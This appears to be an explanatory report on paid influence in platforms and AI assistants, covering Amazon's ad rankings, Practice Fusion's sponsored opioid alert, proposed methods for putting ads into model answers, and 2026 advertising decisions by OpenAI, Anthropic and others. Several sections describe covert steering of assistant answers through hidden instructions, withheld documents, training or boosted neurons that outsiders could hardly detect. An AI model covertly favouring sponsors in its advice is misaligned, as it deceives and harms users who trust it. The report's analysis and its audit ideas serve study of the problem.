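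These correlations cannot show how many of the clicks were caused by position, as an experiment that shuffled the results could. Clicks also don't always lead to purchases, since a shopper may open an ad, see that the product is expensive and go back. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato argue in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* that people who rely on a platform's ranking may keep clicking on inferior ads that it puts first. It is harder to establish whether those people end up with worse products.

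The evidence on price and quality is mixed. In a comparison of sponsored and organic products, the top sponsored ones cost 16% more. But ads also made less established products more visible, as Amazon says they do. Shoppers may therefore be paying some of the 16% to discover unfamiliar products and some to cover what sellers spent on the ads.

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay tested whether Amazon favours its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the search results they saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that looked similar in the data. This advantage was 30–60% as large as the one Amazon gave to sponsored products, so buying an ad raised a product's position more than being an Amazon brand did.

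The comparison is reliable only if the data capture what makes products similar. Amazon may know, for instance, that customers return its batteries less often than a competitor's, which would justify a higher rank. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* has the same weakness but covers far more searches. It found that Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher on average across more than 8 million results on 22 of its national sites, after allowing for basic product characteristics. The gap was about 30 places at first and narrowed shortly after the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, a status that brings limits on self-preferencing. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become worse that autumn, so the timing suggests that Amazon chose to give them at least part of their advantage. Other researchers measured how visible offers were across whole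 marketplaces and found almost no favouritism.

### Doctorow's three steps

The writer Cory Doctorow coined "enshittification" in 2022 for the way he thinks platforms decay, and has often used Amazon as an example. In his account, it happens in this order:

1. The platform is good to its users, often at a loss, until they find it hard to leave.
2. It makes things worse for users to benefit business customers, such as sellers and advertisers, until they depend on it too.
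3. It takes back what it gave the business customers, leaving both groups with just enough to keep them there.

Doctorow says the platform dies after that. He discussed the work on attention rents in *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (2023), a post on his blog, Pluralistic.

Amazon's history fits fairly well with the claim that platforms serve users first and sell influence over them afterwards. In 2005 it launched Prime, which offered unlimited shipping for $79 a year. The FTC quotes a former employee who helped develop Prime as saying the fee was "really about changing people's mentality so they wouldn't shop anywhere else". Amazon began selling ads on a large scale about a decade later, though it had sold some almost from the time Prime began.

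The second step fits Amazon badly. Opening its store to outside sellers helped them, but it also gave shoppers more choice. When ads began to crowd the results, sellers as a group had to pay extra for places that their ordinary selling fees used to cover. According to the FTC, the share of revenue that Amazon took from sellers who used its warehouses rose from 27.6% in 2014 to nearly half by 2022, partly because of higher warehouse fees. The ads made search worse for shoppers and raised sellers' costs, so the second and third steps happened together.

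Sellers have stayed despite their complaints. "We have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it," one of them said, according to the FTC. Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that sellers consider Amazon's fees and policies even worse than when the FTC sued. Amazon's sales still grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026.

Rising sales don't show whether shoppers have stayed with Amazon because they like the store, as its defenders can argue, or because they lack good alternatives, as the FTC thinks. Shoppers may put up with a page of ads because delivery is fast and prices are low, accepting worse search as part of a good deal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need something like the experiment that paid Google users to try Bing.

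The case for ads as a way to discover new products is stronger. A ranking based on past sales favours old products, since a new one cannot collect reviews until people see it. But an auction helps only the newcomers that can afford to bid, and Amazon could instead give new products a few free trial places in the organic ranking, which it also controls.

It is also unclear how much Amazon's behaviour depended on its dominance. Walmart and other retailers have built advertising businesses too, and Nikhil Lai, an analyst at Forrester, told Marketing Dive that such businesses were generally putting revenue ahead of customers' experience. If retailers whose shoppers rely on them much less do the same, users' reliance may affect how much influence a company sells more than whether it sells any.

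## Influence sold inside advice software, and designs for ads in generated text, 2016 to 2026

From July 2016 to spring 2019, American doctors saw prompts in their medical-records software without knowing that an opioid maker had paid for them. The software came from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave it to doctors free and earned money from drug companies. The Los Angeles Times reported in *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) that tens of thousands of doctors' offices used the software, and that the deal became public only through a government investigation.

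### Practice Fusion's pain alert

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how the company sold the alert. Drug companies could pay Practice Fusion to create messages suggesting that a doctor consider a particular test or treatment for the patient in the room. In 2013 it began discussing such a message with a maker of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive painkillers. The statement calls this client "Pharma Co. X", and a separate Department filing names Purdue Pharma as the company that paid the kickbacks. The two companies discussed a tool to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but instead built one to increase sales.

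Staff at Practice Fusion knew the difference between an ad and paid advice. In April 2014 a salesperson was told by email that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", unlike a marketing programme with a banner. A year later, the company calculated that the alert would bring the client 2,777 patients and $8.5–11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

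The contract took effect in March 2016. The drug maker agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the drug maker's products.

The client's marketing staff helped design the alert. If a patient reported pain of at least four out of ten twice within a few months, the software suggested a detailed pain questionnaire and then a treatment plan. The doctor filled in the plan from a drop-down menu, and the marketers asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the change.

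A doctor looking at the menu would have seen nine real treatments in a neutral, alphabetical order, with opioid therapy sixth. The drug maker had bought a prompt to treat pain and a place on the list, rather than the top position an airline might have bought on a reservation screen. National guidelines published that March told doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release versions if they did prescribe opioids. Both companies had read the guidelines, but the alert did not follow them and offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

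The software showed the alerts about 230 million times. Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because doctors whose patients are in more pain would see more alerts. But Practice Fusion told its client in December 2016 that prescriptions had shifted towards extended-release opioids since the alerts began, and it later admitted that the alert had led to additional prescriptions. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, a scholarly review of the case, estimates that there were tens of thousands of these additional prescriptions. Laine and Doctor (2020) report that doctors started more than 700,000 pain care plans because of the alert in 2016 and 2017, and that 20–33% of these plans involved opioids, though some of those patients would have received opioids anyway.

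At the same December meeting, Practice Fusion reported that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of any treatment it had analysed. Those patients may have had pain that was harder to treat. Still, the alert stayed in use for more than two years after the meeting.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million and civil settlements of $118.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlements covered the opioid alert, thirteen other sponsored alerts and false claims about the software's features. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme. Prosecutors relied on a law against kickbacks for recommending goods that federal health programmes pay for, so it would not apply to a commission on a flight.

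The case proves that a company has secretly sold influence over its software's advice. It fits less well with the idea that dominance leads to steering. An internal email from April 2015 mentions "urgency" to bring in revenue, which is closer to Klein and Leffler's reasoning about companies that need money soon. Doctors also had little chance of noticing a bad recommendation, and the harm fell on their patients.

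### Bing Chat's ads and OpenAI's offer to publishers

Microsoft sold ads in its chatbot while Bing was still far behind Google and trying to win users, so it had no captive audience to exploit. Bing Chat launched on 7 February 2023, and Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explores sharing Bing Chat ad revenue with publishers* reports that it carried ads from that day. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive in charge of search, told Fortune (2023) that he expected chat to have fewer ads than ordinary search, but better and more profitable ones.

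On 29 March, in Microsoft's *Driving more traffic and value to publishers from the new Bing*, Mehdi wrote that the company was "exploring placing ads in the chat experience" and sharing the revenue with publishers whose work had contributed to an answer. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft confirms it's testing ads in Bing Chat* (2023) adds that Microsoft had reportedly tested paid links below the answers. Quartz described another format, a tiny blue superscript beside a word. It resembled Bing's citation marks, so a reader in a hurry could have mistaken the ad for a source.

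In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek reported on a leaked presentation in which OpenAI offered selected publishers priority placement in ChatGPT. The Decoder says Adweek had also spoken to four people in the industry. According to GPP, which covers publishing, the benefits were more prominent links, branded displays, a guaranteed payment and a variable payment. OpenAI replied that the report contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information", as quoted in TechYes' *From ChatGPT to Gemini*.

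Under this offer, OpenAI would have paid the publishers, whereas a sponsor normally pays the platform. But a better position was still part of what publishers would have received in exchange for training data and the right to display their work. Someone who asked about the news could not have told whether a link came first because of its quality or because of a contract. The reports describe an offer but do not establish that ChatGPT ever ranked a partner higher.

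### Ads that leave the answer alone

A sponsor's money could affect an AI assistant's answer through the model's training, its hidden instructions, the documents it looks up or the way it chooses each word. A platform could also leave the answer unchanged and sell an ad slot below it or between its paragraphs. OpenAI says the ads it introduced in ChatGPT in 2026 are separate from the answers.

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed an auction for ad slots between paragraphs of a model's answer. Advertisers write their ads beforehand, so the platform can check them, and bid on broad categories such as airlines or hotels without seeing anyone's conversation. Once the model has written an answer, the platform estimates how well each category fits each slot.

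Suppose a travel answer has one gap, after a paragraph about transport. The platform estimates an 80% chance that the reader is interested in airlines at that point and a 10% chance that they are interested in hotels. An airline has bid 10 cents for the airline category, and a hotel has bid 20 cents for the hotel category.

- Airline: 10 × 0.8 = 8 cents
- Hotel: 20 × 0.1 = 2 cents

The airline wins and pays 2 cents, which is what the slot was worth to the hotel. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, this kind of auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

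The design hides the conversation from advertisers but not from the platform, which has to analyse it to place the ad. It also gives the platform an interest in what the model writes about. An answer with a section on hotels has room for a hotel ad, so a platform could earn more by training its model to include such sections. Brin and Page worried similarly about search engines that profit from gaps in their results.

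When ads appear in separate slots, outsiders can check their labels and record which questions trigger them. They could test whether advertising has also changed the answers by comparing many answers from accounts with and without ads. This would work only if both kinds of account used the same model and the platform had not already trained that model to suit its advertisers.

### Documents and hidden instructions

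Many assistants look up documents before they answer. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes how a platform could search for sponsored material at the same time and give the model both sets of results. If someone asked for running shoes under $100, a new shoe company could pay to have its product discussed in the answer alongside established brands. In Wu and Bao's design, tags mark the sponsored text and the platform tracks which source contributed to each word, so it could disclose the sponsor's part, though a less scrupulous platform could leave out the tags.

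A platform could also steer users by withholding documents from the model. If the assistant's search returns only the $420 flight, the model can recommend the best flight it found and the user still overpays. Amazon allegedly did something similar by showing expert recommendations for tablets only if they included the Kindle.

When an assistant lists its sources, a researcher can ask thousands of questions and count how often each source appears. A publisher might appear often because its articles are good, so the most useful evidence would be a sudden change in how often it appears after it signed a contract. The list would not include documents that the platform withheld, so the researcher would have to find those another way.

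Hidden instructions are easier to change. Platforms and the businesses that use their models can add text the user doesn't see to a conversation, such as a sentence instructing the model to favour an airline. A user may be able to get the assistant to repeat its instructions, and an authentic copy that named the airline would be strong evidence. But the user couldn't be sure the copy was accurate or complete, and the platform might add the sentence only when someone seemed ready to buy.

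### Training models to weave in ads

A platform could train a model to advertise without special instructions. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides 58,999 examples of answers with ads woven into them. Language models wrote all but 623, which came from sponsored segments of YouTube videos. The researchers found that the models used four main strategies to connect a question to a product: shared values, a similar lifestyle or style, an emotional need, and a similar kind of craftsmanship. In the emotional strategy, the model identifies the feeling behind a question and presents the product as a relief. If a user mentioned a funeral, an assistant using this strategy would be using their grief to sell them something.

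Training could also make a model favour a particular brand. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers this impractical for advertising, because sponsors change from one question to the next and retraining is slow. It could still happen by accident. Wu and Bao point out that companies use people's reactions to past answers to train new models. If some of those answers contained ads and nobody marked them, the model could keep favouring a sponsor that had stopped paying.

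Paid influence added through training is hard to detect from outside, because there is no instruction that could leak and no sponsored document to find. Researchers could compare a new version of the model with an old one, but if the new version recommended a brand more often, the cause might be payment or more writing about that brand on the web.

A second model can also rewrite the finished answer to include an ad. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this in *PILA*. It receives the user's question, the original answer and an ad, and returns a new answer with the sponsored passage between tags. Because it needs no access to the first model, a travel site could attach it to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic without the developer's help.

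PILA also has a setting, *ρ*, that controls how strongly it advertises. PILA compares the probability that the trained rewriter gives each word with the probability from the same model before training, and *ρ* sets how much to exaggerate the difference. For example, if the choice is between a sponsor's name and a neutral word, and training has raised the name's probability from 20% to 40%, that probability stays at 40% when *ρ* is 0 and rises to 64% when *ρ* is 1.

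When PILA rewrote answers from seven commercial models, the answers' average scores rose by 17–18%. Another AI model gave the scores, and a third of each score measured how effective the ad was, so the increase does not mean that users would prefer these answers to ones without ads. Users could spot the ad only if the platform turned the tags into a visible label. The first model writes a complete answer without the ad, so if the company kept that answer, an investigator with access to its records could compare the two versions to find the ad.

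### An auction for each word

Language models write one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed letting advertisers bid to change the probabilities. Each advertiser has its own language model, and the auction averages their probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids:

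*q* = (*b*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)

where *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the bids, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities from the two advertisers' models, and *q* is the result.

Suppose Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort are bidding on an ad for holidays in Hawaii, and the first word will be either "Fly" or "Stay". Alpha's model gives "Fly" a probability of 90%, and Beta's gives it 10%. Alpha bids 3 cents and Beta bids 1 cent. The auction gives "Fly" a probability of (3 × 90% + 1 × 10%) / 4 = 70%. If Alpha had bid nothing, the probability would have been 10%.

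The platform then draws a random number between 0 and 100 and writes "Fly" if the number is below 70. Alpha pays only if its bid changed the word, and it pays the smallest bid that would have changed it.

| Number drawn | Word | Word if Alpha had bid nothing | Alpha pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fly | Fly | nothing |
| 30 | Fly | Stay | 0.33 cents |
| 50 | Fly | Stay | 1 cent |
| 80 | Stay | Stay | nothing |

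On average over all possible draws, Alpha pays about 0.51 cents for this word, and Beta, whose bid raised the chance of "Stay" from 10% to 30%, pays about 0.09 cents. The two models then produce probabilities for the next word, and the process repeats until the ad is complete.

With this rule, a higher bid never moves the probabilities away from those of the advertiser's own model. Dütting and colleagues show that this can happen under another natural rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the ad mentioned only the airline when Alpha's bid was relatively high, only the resort when it was low, and both in between.

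Dütting and colleagues at Google Research designed the auction for space reserved for commercial content. Dütting and Zuo state that their examples are not announcements of any change to Google's ads. Nobody in this auction bids on the user's behalf. If a platform used the same method for the answer itself, it would have to include its own model in the average, and that model's weight would determine how much of the answer was for sale.

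Even a small weight for an advertiser could matter. If an honest model would recommend Alpha in 50% of answers, giving a tenth of the weight to Alpha's own model, which always recommends Alpha, would raise that share to 55%. An outsider who knew the original share would have to ask the question about 800 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and outsiders would not normally know it.

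The token auction also has practical problems. Feizi and colleagues noted in *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) that advertisers would have to communicate a lot to express a preference about every token, and suggested that they bid on the finished text instead. Xu and colleagues add that holding auctions while the model writes slows down the answer, may reveal the user's words to advertisers and can produce false claims about products.

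### Selling a model's neurons

Yun and colleagues proposed selling sponsors influence over a model's internal workings. Language models contain many small units called neurons, which produce numbers as the model processes text. The researchers looked for neurons that made a model more likely to name one brand but not its competitors. Scaling up the output of those neurons made the model recommend the brand more strongly, without any change to its instructions. Boosting one brand had little effect on the others, so a platform could sell boosts to several sponsors at once.

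Each advertiser chooses from a menu of prices for boosting different numbers of neurons. Suppose boosting 10 neurons costs 1 cent per answer and leads to clicks on 2% of answers, while boosting 50 costs 6 cents and leads to clicks on 4%. A hotel that values a click at $2 gains 3 cents per answer from the first option and 2 cents from the second, so it chooses 10 neurons. A hotel that values a click at $3 gains 5 cents from the first and 6 cents from the second, so it chooses 50.

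The platform sets prices to maximise its revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality, so aggressive advertising becomes more expensive if it makes answers worse. But the platform chooses the weight, much as Amazon set its own "cost of defect". A language model estimates quality by how helpful, coherent and relevant the answer is, and a well-written recommendation of the $420 flight could score highly on all three.

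An outsider who obtained the model's instructions and the documents it used would find no trace of the sponsor. Wu and Bao suggest asking the same question from different accounts and locations, because targeted ads should vary while the genuine advice stays the same. This comparison would miss a sponsor that paid to influence everyone's answers. They also suggest using a second model to remove promotional content, but doubt that it could recognise an ad that reads like ordinary advice.

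People with access to a platform's records would be much better able to detect paid influence. Sponsors want to know what their money buys, so a platform that sells influence has a reason to measure it. Practice Fusion gave its client a presentation with charts of how prescriptions had changed since the alert began, and federal prosecutors later used it as evidence.

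## Which AI companies adopted advertising and which refused, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard that he saw ads as a "last resort" (The Business Index, *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion*, 2026). ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By December they were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, but OpenAI was still spending far more than it earned.

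### What free users cost and what ads bring in

An assistant runs a large model for every answer, so a user who asks twice as many questions costs roughly twice as much to serve. Altman put the cost at a few cents per chat in December 2022. Computing has become much cheaper since then, but newer models often use more of it for each answer.

About nine in ten people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In August 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users. On 2 December OpenAI announced that it had passed 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report.

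OpenAI's losses have grown faster than it planned. Internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), but the operating loss in the third quarter alone was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it expected in January, according to Huxiu. Much of that goes to training models and building capacity, so free users are only part of the reason for the losses. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person familiar with its finances quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), which would last nearly three years at this rate.

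Ads fall far short of covering the cost of ChatGPT's free users. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year, spread over 900 million free users, is $3.33 each. If a free user asks five questions a day, that is less than a fifth of a cent per question. If each answer costs half a cent, ads would cover a little over a third of the cost. Revenue per user varies widely, since many free users live in countries where ChatGPT shows no ads, and an American looking for a mortgage is worth far more to advertisers than a student doing homework.

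### How OpenAI changed its mind

Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, but by June 2025 he said he was not totally against ads. He still thought changing the model's answers for whoever paid most would destroy users' trust. OpenAI had also hired Fidji Simo, who had helped build Facebook's advertising business, to run its consumer products.

On 2 December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" and moved staff onto improving ChatGPT to compete with a much stronger Gemini from Google. It announced ads on 16 January 2026, after this reorganisation, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). Competition therefore seems to have delayed the ads by making OpenAI improve ChatGPT first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) links the decision to a possible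 share sale, before which OpenAI wanted more sources of revenue.

In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo set out five principles. The main one was answer independence, the promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Simo also promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and always to offer a way to avoid ads.

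OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Free users could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. It published neither the measures nor the numbers, and the few dismissals could mean that people simply ignored the ads.

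Revenue then grew quickly. Companies usually report it as an annualised rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. ChatGPT's ads reached a rate of $100 million in March. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, announced a rate of $1 billion and ads in more than 40 countries. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

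These rates make the business look larger than it has been. If the rate climbed steadily between those dates, OpenAI will have earned somewhat less than $1 billion from ads in 2026. Its targets were $2.5 billion for the year and $100 billion by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). EMARKETER expects advertisers to spend only $5.41 billion on all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, ads make up about 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue. Forlini puts that total at roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

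OpenAI ran ChatGPT without ads for three years and began selling them once hundreds of millions of people were using it. That order fits the idea that platforms serve users first and sell influence over them later. The motive fits less well, because OpenAI turned to ads because it needed money and had just declared an emergency over a competitor, rather than because users had nowhere else to go. This is closer to Klein and Leffler's reasoning about a company that cannot wait for future profits. So far OpenAI has sold labelled ads beside the answer, and only tests and audits can settle whether the answers stay independent.

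### Companies that refused or held back

On 4 February, five days before ChatGPT's ads started, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them. *Claude is a space to think* argues that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, often about personal matters. In its example of a user who has trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one that depended on ads would have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic objects even to ads that don't affect the answer, because they would give it a reason to keep people in the app when a short conversation might help them more. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has built them into its revenue targets, and the Google emails of 2019 are good evidence for this.

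Anthropic then ran Super Bowl commercials in which advisers interrupted personal advice to recommend a product. Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had said it would never run ads that way. He had a point, since the commercials showed advisers steering people toward products, while OpenAI was about to sell labelled ads. He also complained that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while ChatGPT was free for people who could not pay.

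Refusing ads cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's customers are businesses and developers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad business, or any sign of plans for one, in the IPO documents Anthropic filed in October. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, though it lost $693 million over the first half of the year. Anthropic left room to change its policy, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision. It has since gained public shareholders, who may one day question why it forgoes ad revenue.

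Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried ads and gave them up. In November 2024 it began showing sponsored follow-up questions beside its answers, explaining that subscriptions alone would not bring in enough to share with publishers. Its own model answered those questions, and sponsors could not edit the answers. In February 2026 executives said the company was phasing out the ads because they could make users doubt everything else on the page. Perplexity was small and losing money and still put users' trust ahead of ad revenue, though the ads had earned little.

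Google sells more ads than any other company and puts them beside the AI answers in its search engine, but it kept them out of its Gemini app. In December 2025 Dan Taylor, a Google advertising executive, denied a report that ads were coming to the app in 2026 and said there were no plans for them. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he was surprised that OpenAI had moved so early and questioned how ads fit with an assistant people are supposed to trust. Google could wait because its search ads pay for Gemini. If platforms turned to ads mainly because their users relied on them, Google might have been expected to go first, since its users are the most entrenched.

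### Companies that already lived on ads

Microsoft's assistant has never had an ad-free period. Microsoft carried ads over from Bing Chat to its successor, Copilot, and introduced formats designed for conversations in 2025. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), Microsoft says that sponsored content stays distinct from Copilot's own answers and that whole conversations help it choose more relevant ads.

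Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see an ad for boots. Meta says this makes its recommendations more relevant. The practice targets ads rather than steering the assistant's answers, so the answer about hiking may still be good. But Meta can profit from a conversation without placing an ad near it, and a user who looked only at the chat would find nothing to object to. In September 2026, Meta added subscriptions that allow heavier use of its AI features and kept the basic service free.

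In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that his company xAI would put ads in the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to help pay for its expensive chips. He went further than the others in describing what advertisers might get. He thought the ideal moment to advertise a solution was when a user was trying to solve that problem, which is also when the user most needs advice that nobody has paid for.

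### The case for ads

At Davos in January, Friar defended OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, saying the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026).

There is a serious argument that ads widen access to AI assistants. ChatGPT Go costs $96 a year, which is a lot of money in much of the world, and many people have no way to pay an American company online. Without ads, they may have only a much weaker assistant, or none. Someone who uses ChatGPT to understand a letter from a hospital or prepare for an exam gains far more than they lose by scrolling past an ad at the bottom of the screen. Advertisers also pay more to reach rich users, so ads shown to the rich fund most of the service, and the poor still get to use it. Companies that rely on subscriptions have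 less reason to build anything for people who will never subscribe.

So far, though, investors and subscribers pay for nearly all of ChatGPT's free service, and it was free before it had ads. Ads might keep it free when investors want their money back, or pay for better models and higher usage limits in the meantime.

#### Who gains in theory

Ji and colleagues modelled how a platform would redesign all its plans if it could sell ads. The platform chooses the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. Quality covers the choice of model, how long it reasons and how many messages the user may send. Users differ in how much they value quality, a number *θ* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The benefit to a user is

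*θq*(1 − *δα*) − *T*

where *q* is quality, *α* is the amount of advertising (from 0 to 1), *T* is the price, and *δ* is the share of the assistant's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. Ads might do this by biasing recommendations, or by making people too wary to share details that would improve the answer. The platform earns the price plus its ad revenue, which rises with quality because a better assistant can match ads to users more accurately. Its computing costs rise faster and faster as quality improves.

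The platform doesn't know how much each user values quality. If it improves a cheap plan, some people on an expensive plan will switch down. Without ads, the platform therefore gives the bottom half of users nothing useful, even though it could serve many of them at a profit if others wouldn't switch down. Ads make it worth serving some of them. In one of the researchers' settings, where a full load of ads destroys 60% of an answer's usefulness, 100 users would divide as follows.

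| Users, from those who value quality least to most | What they get | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Ads, but no useful service | No change |
| 25 | Useful service with full ads | Better off, having had nothing |
| 17 | Useful service with full ads | Better off |
| 18 | Service with some ads | Worse off |
| 15 | The same ad-free service as before | Worse off, because it costs more |

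The people in the last row never see an ad, but they lose because their plan costs more. Suppose someone values an ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan, which costs $8, at $18. The middle plan would leave them $10 better off, so the platform can charge at most $20 for the ad-free plan. Now suppose the platform puts ads in the middle plan, which lowers its value to this person to $13, and cuts its price to $6. The middle plan would then leave them only $7 better off, so the platform can charge up to $23 for the ad-free plan. In the example with 100 users, the price of the best plan rises by about 5%.

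In that example the losses of the 33 users at the top are about four times the gains of the 42 who benefit. The model measures benefit by what people are willing to pay, so a poor student who could pay only $1 counts for little, however much the assistant helps. Anyone who thinks access matters most for people like that student can accept the whole model and still favour ads despite the larger losses. Ji and colleagues also show that, throughout the range of cases they study, ads make users and the platform better off in total, because the platform's extra profit exceeds any net loss to users.

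#### Why a limit can beat a ban

A regulator could limit the amount of advertising on any plan. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a full load of ads removes 90% of the assistant's usefulness, but better answers also raise ad revenue a lot. Users' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 with a limit of 78% of the maximum.

The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the platform has to offer subscribers a better deal to keep them. It also leaves enough ad revenue to make serving free users worthwhile. A much stricter limit can be worse than a ban, because it removes most of the money that paid for free service while leaving some of the harm. The result depends heavily on the numbers. In the example with 100 users, a ban would increase users' total benefit, but a slight limit would reduce it because some users who had just gained access would lose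 that access again.

Nobody has measured how much ads reduce an assistant's usefulness, so a regulator cannot use the model to decide where to set the limit. The model also assumes a single platform, whose users know how good each plan is. If ads made the answers worse in a way that users could not see, as with the traveller who never learns of the $300 fare, people would keep paying the same price for a worse plan. The platform would then have less reason to restrict ads than it does in the model.

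### What a subscription changes

In Hagiu and Jullien's model, charging users gives a platform less reason to steer them away from what they were looking for. But people on ChatGPT's Go plan pay a fee and still see ads, so a subscription alone doesn't stop a company from taking sponsors' money. The company would also have to promise not to take any, including commissions on what an AI agent buys.

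Even then the platform's interests would differ from the user's. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 600 questions, each of which costs 2 cents to answer well. If the platform quietly sends them to a smaller model that costs 1 cent per question, it saves $6 a month, and the subscriber may never notice. A company that charges by usage, as Anthropic does in addition to selling subscriptions, has the opposite incentive, because it earns more when its model does more work than the task needs.

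These conflicts are milder than steering in one respect. Skimping on an answer saves the platform a cent or so and gives the user a somewhat worse answer, while steering a traveller to the $420 flight costs them $120. Skimping is also easier to catch, because researchers already run standard tests on paid models and could see a fall in quality, whereas steering can leave an answer's score unchanged.

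## How ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI answers work, 2026

People who use ChatGPT for free or on the cheap Go plan may see an ad below an answer. OpenAI explained how its software chooses that ad in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, posted on its *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps, and OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), covers the auction and billing.

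### From a message to an ad

Suppose someone in Denver tells ChatGPT that they have a toddler and that their sister is getting married in New York in June, then asks, "What's the easiest way to get there?" The question alone gives an advertiser almost no useful information, so the ad system uses the whole conversation. It turns the conversation into search queries and an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model that OpenAI has fine-tuned also interprets the conversation and picks candidate ads.

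Advertisers on ChatGPT can supply "context hints" that describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear, such as "family trips to New York". These hints are looser than search advertising keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. If the user has left ad personalisation on, the system can also choose ads based on their wider use of ChatGPT, including past chats.

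The system then removes ads that break OpenAI's rules, don't match the advertiser's targeting or have used up their budget. It also estimates how relevant each remaining ad is and how likely the user is to respond to it. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18.

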